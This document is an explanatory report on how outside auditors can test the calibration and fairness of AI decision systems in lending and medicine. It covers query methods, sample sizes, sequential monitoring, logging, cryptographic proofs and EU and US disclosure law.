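According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), outside researchers and civil society groups can typically only send queries, a company's own staff can usually see everything, and regulators and contracted auditors fall in between. The most independent auditors therefore tend to have the least access.

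An outside auditor can use published figures to check whether a test was large enough to measure the reported calibration error. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) calculates that the test used to obtain a widely cited expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.012 for an image classifier was too small to measure an error that low.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some services return only a decision. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show that an auditor can still measure the quality of the hidden probabilities if she can choose the decision threshold. For each case, she picks a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 and learns only whether the probability reaches it. She then records a loss:

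- 2(1 − *t*) if the event happened and the probability was below *t*
- 2*t* if the event didn't happen and the probability was at least *t*
- 0 otherwise

The average of these losses is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. For example, if the hidden probability is 30% and the event happened, the expected loss is 0.7² = 0.49, which is that case's Brier score. The random thresholds add noise, but with 1,000 cases the standard error from this noise is at most 0.018.

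Estimating calibration error takes far more data when the auditor can't see the probabilities. Under the bounds that Plaud and colleagues derive, halving the estimate's typical error then takes 32 times as many cases, compared with eight times as many when the probabilities are visible.

The method works on some commercial language models because their providers let callers add a constant to the score of a chosen token. To test whether a model gives "yes" a probability of at least 80%, the auditor subtracts 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 80/20) from the score for "yes" and checks whether the model still answers "yes". This requires a question with two one-token answers and a model that always gives the higher-scoring one.

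An auditor can't establish through queries alone that customers get the system she tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a provider could similarly detect queries that look like an audit and handle them differently. The auditor can reduce this risk by making her queries resemble ordinary ones and comparing the answers with logged decisions.

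### An audit in five steps

Two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts from the same data if nobody has specified which claim they are testing. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had flagged as high-risk. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated for each group.

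A perfectly calibrated tool can still flag a larger share of the people who don't reoffend in one group than in another. Suppose a tool gives everyone a reoffending risk of 20% or 60%, flags the people at 60%, and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. In one group of 100 people, 50 are at 60%, so the tool flags 20 of the 60 people who don't reoffend, or 33%. In another group of 100, only 20 are at 60%, so the tool flags 8 of the 72 who don't reoffend, or 11%.

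A workable audit therefore goes in this order:

1. Fix the claim and the tolerance.
2. Obtain a reference set that the provider has not seen.
3. Choose the groups to compare.
4. Run the system and compare its stated probabilities with the outcomes.
5. Report the result with the audit's own margin of error.

Suppose a lender claims that its average stated probability of repayment is within 5 percentage points of the actual repayment rate in every age group. The auditor could use credit-bureau records to build a reference set of other lenders' loans. This set would include outcomes for some people this lender would have refused, but not for people every lender refused. Using cases supplied by the lender would be cheaper, but the auditor would have to trust that they were representative.

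An outside auditor should choose the groups before she sees any results, and include any group the lender has a reason to avoid. She also needs to know who belongs to each group, which can be hard to find out for ethnicity or health. A July 2026 EU regulation lets providers and users of AI systems process this sensitive data to detect bias, but only if no other party gets access to it. The auditor may therefore have to collect the data herself or have the provider run the comparison under her supervision.

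Suppose the lender's average stated probability for borrowers under 25 is 85%, and 78 of the 100 in the reference set repaid. The gap is 7 points, but the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true gap could be between zero and 15. The auditor can't tell whether the lender met its tolerance, and should report the result as inconclusive, not as a pass. If she found the same rates among 2,000 borrowers under 25, the gap would be between about 5.2 and 8.8 points, and the claim would fail.

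### How large the reference set has to be

The lender's claim compares two averages. Measuring ECE is harder, because the auditor has to estimate a gap at every level of confidence. Wang shows that the smallest calibration error an auditor can reliably measure is roughly

(*L* × error rate / number of cases)<sup>1/3</sup>

where *L* limits how sharply the gap can change from one confidence level to the next. With *L* = 1 and an error rate of 15%, this is 2.2 points for 14,042 test questions and 8.4 points for 250. With 14,042 questions, the margin for accuracy is only about 0.6 points. The formula is better for showing how the margin changes with sample size than for calculating an exact margin, because the proof doesn't determine the constant in front of it.

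Better systems are also harder to audit. If a provider halves its error rate, the auditor will usually want to halve her margin of error too, which takes four times as many cases. Small groups also require larger samples. Testing a group that makes up 5% of the population takes a random sample 20 times as large as testing the whole population, unless the auditor can select members of that group directly.

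Wang calculates that checking ten groups to within 2 points would take 1.25 million labelled cases if the smallest group is 5% of the population and the error rate is 5%. That is more than the roughly 700,000 labelled medical images he counts as available. The figure looks too high because it multiplies the sample needed for the smallest group by ten, when one sample can cover all ten groups, since each person has an age, a sex and an ethnicity. By the same formula, a single sample of about 125,000 would give every group enough cases, before any allowance for making ten comparisons.

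An auditor cannot check a system's reported uncertainty without collecting correct answers. A calibrated system and a badly calibrated one can give the same outputs on the same cases, and only the true outcomes distinguish them. Wang concludes that neither a system's assessment of itself nor another language model's assessment can replace labels. A second model that gave the right answers would help, but the auditor would need labelled cases to check that its answers were right.

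### Saving labels or saving queries

An auditor who chooses cases carefully needs fewer of them. The right method depends on whether labels or queries are harder to obtain.

If each label requires a sleep study or a specialist, an auditor can first check how confident the system is about every case, then pay for labels at the confidence levels where she knows least about its accuracy. Wang proves that halving the margin of error then takes four times as many labels instead of eight. In his test on three language models, 2,000 questions chosen this way gave estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) that were off by less than one point.

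Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, consider the opposite situation, where the auditor already has about 50,000 texts with known answers and group labels but has to pay for each query. Their method, BAFA, estimates how much better a system ranks cases in one group than in another, measured by the difference in AUROC:

1. Query a small, balanced sample of texts.
2. Train two small language models to imitate the scores received so far. Train one to make the difference between the groups as large as those scores allow, and the other to make it as small as possible.
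3. Query the texts on which the two imitations disagree most.
4. Repeat until their estimates of the difference are close enough, then report the midpoint.

Hartmann and colleagues first audited a detector of toxic comments in which they had planted a large bias. BAFA's average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for a random sample balanced across groups. When they audited GPT-4.1-mini's guesses of people's occupations from biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and the balanced sample 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the saving there was small, at 148 queries compared with 212.

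The researchers knew the true difference, so they could count the queries needed to bring the error below the target. An auditor doesn't know the true difference, so she has to stop when the two imitations agree. Their agreement is good evidence only if models of that kind can imitate the real system well.

BAFA also measures ranking, not calibration, so it would not detect a provider lowering a system's confidence about everyone in a group without changing the order in which the system ranks them.

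### Monitoring that stays valid at every look

A system can pass an audit and drift afterwards, so the auditor has to keep testing it. But repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. If she tests each month's cases at the 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated system has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that daily checks will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

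Testing by betting avoids this problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the provider's claim, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Suppose the system gives every patient in a series a 30% risk of having a condition, and she suspects that the real risk is 40%. Whenever a patient has the condition, she multiplies her money by 0.40/0.30, or about 1.33. Whenever a patient doesn't, she multiplies it by 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. If 30% is right, the average multiplier is 0.3 × (0.40/0.30) + 0.7 × (0.60/0.70) = 1, so she can't expect to make a profit.

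If the claim is true, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, according to an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. So she can check her winnings after every patient, for as long as she likes, and reject the claim if they reach £20. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces the approach to early work by the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins.

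In the earlier table of stated probabilities, 78 of the 200 patients given a 30% risk had the condition. Betting on 40% would have turned £1 into about £38, enough to reject the claim. This evidence is weaker than the ordinary test gave, because the betting test allows the results to be checked at any time. If the claim were true, the £1 would grow to £38 at some point at most once in 38 times, whereas chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the table less than once in 100 times.

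The auditor must place each bet before she knows the outcome. If she doesn't know whether the true rate is higher or lower than stated, she can divide her £1 between the two possibilities. She can also bet only on cases with a particular feature, as in *Bet on Features* (2026), which tests forecasts of quantiles. Its weakest requirement is calibration on average, and a forecaster who fails on any one feature also fails its strictest requirement. Betting remains valid if the auditor chooses questions as she goes, provided every question has some chance of selection. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if some questions have a very small chance of selection, she can make only small bets, which slows the test down.

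Some monitors detect only change. Farran's PITMonitor compares each new result with earlier ones and looks for a shift in the pattern, so it won't flag a system that has always been equally wrong. It would be a poor defence against a provider that was dishonest from the start. The signal also fades as more results come in after a change, so the monitor may miss a change it doesn't detect early.

An alarm is more useful if it indicates what needs correcting. When interest rates fall, for example, more homeowners pay off their mortgages early by refinancing, and a model may predict too few early repayments even though it still ranks borrowers correctly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates errors in the total from errors in the ranking by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and testing whether they came from the borrowers with high scores. If the link between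 scores and early repayment is as strong as claimed, the main test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Xu applied the method to American home loans from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model retrained every year and one left unchanged. A monitor of the overall level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, but the main test of the link never did. A more sensitive rule signalled in April 2018 that the link had weakened for the unchanged model. That rule has a weaker guarantee, which is that a false alarm will take at least 20 months on average, but in simulations where the link stayed constant, it raised one in only about 2% of runs over the same period.

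### What the provider must log

None of these tests is possible if the provider keeps only its final decisions. For each case, including those it refuses or refers, it should log:

- the inputs, the time and the exact version of the model
- the probability the model produced, before any software converts it into a "confidence" field
- the threshold, and whether the system decided the case or referred it
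- the final decision and who made it
- the outcome, if anyone observes it, and the date it became known
- the person's group, or a key that lets an authorised auditor look it up

The provider also has to lock in each prediction before the outcome is known, or it could change predictions afterwards to make its record look better. To do this, it can send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would no longer match the log if anyone edited an entry.

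Current practice seems to fall well short of this. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers had shown some concern for principles such as privacy and fairness. Only 2.1% of the 5,733 calls to software libraries for these purposes concerned fairness, and the developers did not log the resulting measures. Banks and hospitals may keep better records than these projects.

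The EU's AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. This may be long enough to investigate an accident, but a borrower may default on a mortgage years after taking it out, and by then a lender that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the prediction.

### A lender that fakes doubt

A provider can also falsify the uncertainty its model reports. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model report low confidence about them and sends them to a slow, demanding review. Many give up, and the lender's records show cautious reviews rather than refusals.

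The researchers demonstrated the manipulation on a public credit dataset. They targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2.2% of the data. The model's confidence in its predictions for these people fell, but it predicted repayment as accurately as before.

| | Honest model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for everyone | 91.7% | 91.8% |
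| Accuracy for the targeted people | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| ECE | 0.0094 | 0.0292 |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. The ECE tripled to 2.9 points, but that would not look suspicious by itself, since the unmanipulated versions of two image models in the same study had an ECE of almost 7 points. The manipulation is easier to see at the confidence level the model gave the targeted people, where stated confidence and accuracy differed by 11 points.

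The gap is larger still if the auditor tests the right group. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence for people it gets right 94% of the time. If the 60% were accurate, the auditor would expect about 30 correct answers among 50 of these people, give or take 3.5, but would count about 47. Finding those 50 is difficult because, if the group makes up 2.2% of applicants, a random reference set has to contain about 2,300 people to include that many.

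### Proving calibration without revealing the model

A dishonest lender could also send the auditor invented confidence scores. She could prevent this by running the model herself, but lenders treat their models as trade secrets. Rabanser and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else. Their protocol has four steps:

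1. The lender commits to its model, which prevents it from substituting another one later in the audit.
2. It runs the model on the reference set and proves that each confidence score came from that model.
3. It sorts the cases by confidence and proves how far confidence and accuracy differ in each bin.
4. The auditor learns only whether every bin is within the tolerance.

The lender should have to commit to the model before it sees the reference set, because otherwise it could adjust the model to those cases.

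The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model on an ordinary laptop. For a much larger model that estimates age from photographs of faces, the researchers put the time at 333 seconds per case. At those speeds, a reference set of 2,300 cases would take about 16 minutes for the credit model and nearly nine days for the face model. The face model would also require the two parties to exchange 1.27 gigabytes of data per case.

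Passing the audit means little if the reference set leaves out the people the lender has targeted. The manipulation became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of these people from the set. A milder manipulation is also harder to detect, but the lender's model would then separate the targeted people less clearly from everyone else.

A failed test doesn't prove intent, because many models are miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. An investigator could look at earlier versions of the model to see when the uncertainty about the group appeared, and whether anything in the data explains it.

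The proof does not rule out two kinds of evasion. The lender could commit to one model and use another for real decisions, and preventing this would require a further proof that each customer's result came from the committed model. The lender could also leave the probabilities alone and apply a stricter referral threshold to the people it wants to avoid. An auditor with the logs can check for this by comparing referral rates between groups at the same stated confidence.

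### What the law lets people see

None of the main European and American rules on credit decisions and medical software gives a person the right to know how uncertain her own result is. Some imply that the organisation using a system should know something about the system's uncertainty.

| Rule | Who gets what | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system get instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations | Implied |
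| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseers must be able to interpret the output and override it | Implied |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it, with the metrics used | Implied |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Affected people get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Absent |
| EU data protection law | Affected people get meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Absent |
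| US credit law | Refused applicants get the main reasons | Absent |
| US medical-device law | Doctors get a summary of test results for some devices | Absent for a single patient |

Article 14 requires an overseer to interpret a risk score properly, which seems hard to do without knowing how reliable the score is. But none of the AI Act's articles in the table mentions calibration, intervals or confidence, and a provider could argue that an overall accuracy figure is enough. Technical standards could settle the question. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of those for high-risk systems, on quality management.

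Articles 13 to 15 do not apply yet because the European Union's July 2026 regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then can generally stay there without meeting the rules until their design changes significantly. For regulated products, the Commission can limit Articles 13 to 15 where other EU law gives equivalent protection. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

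Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is among those postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use this right before December 2027.

EU data protection law already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's creditworthiness too low. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the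 result might be.

That kind of explanation would help someone find a wrong input or see how close she was to a threshold, but it would not show whether similar people repay at the stated rate. If a company claims the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides what the person may see. A confidence score that a company stores about an identified person is probably personal data, so she may be able to request a copy. The law doesn't require the company to calculate a score, however.

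In the United States, the labelling of software that helps radiologists assess suspected cancers must include a detailed summary of performance tests, with results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. Doctors can use this to judge how reliable the software is for a type of patient, but not for a particular scan. Some software that advises doctors isn't regulated as a medical device. One condition for this is that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, which requires the software to explain its recommendations but not to report how uncertain they are.

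An American lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It can't just say that her score was too low. If it used a credit bureau's score, it must also disclose that score and the range of scores the system can give, such as 300 to 850. An applicant could easily mistake this range for the uncertainty in her own score.

These rules offer less protection when a lender discourages an applicant without refusing them. A lender normally has 30 days to decide on a completed application. If information is missing, it can send a notice asking for it by a deadline, and if the applicant doesn't reply, it doesn't have to give any reasons. A lender could therefore claim to be uncertain about particular applicants, ask them for documents that are hard to obtain, and wait for them to give up. Discriminating in this way on grounds such as race or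 age would still be illegal, but the applicants would have no statement of reasons to challenge.
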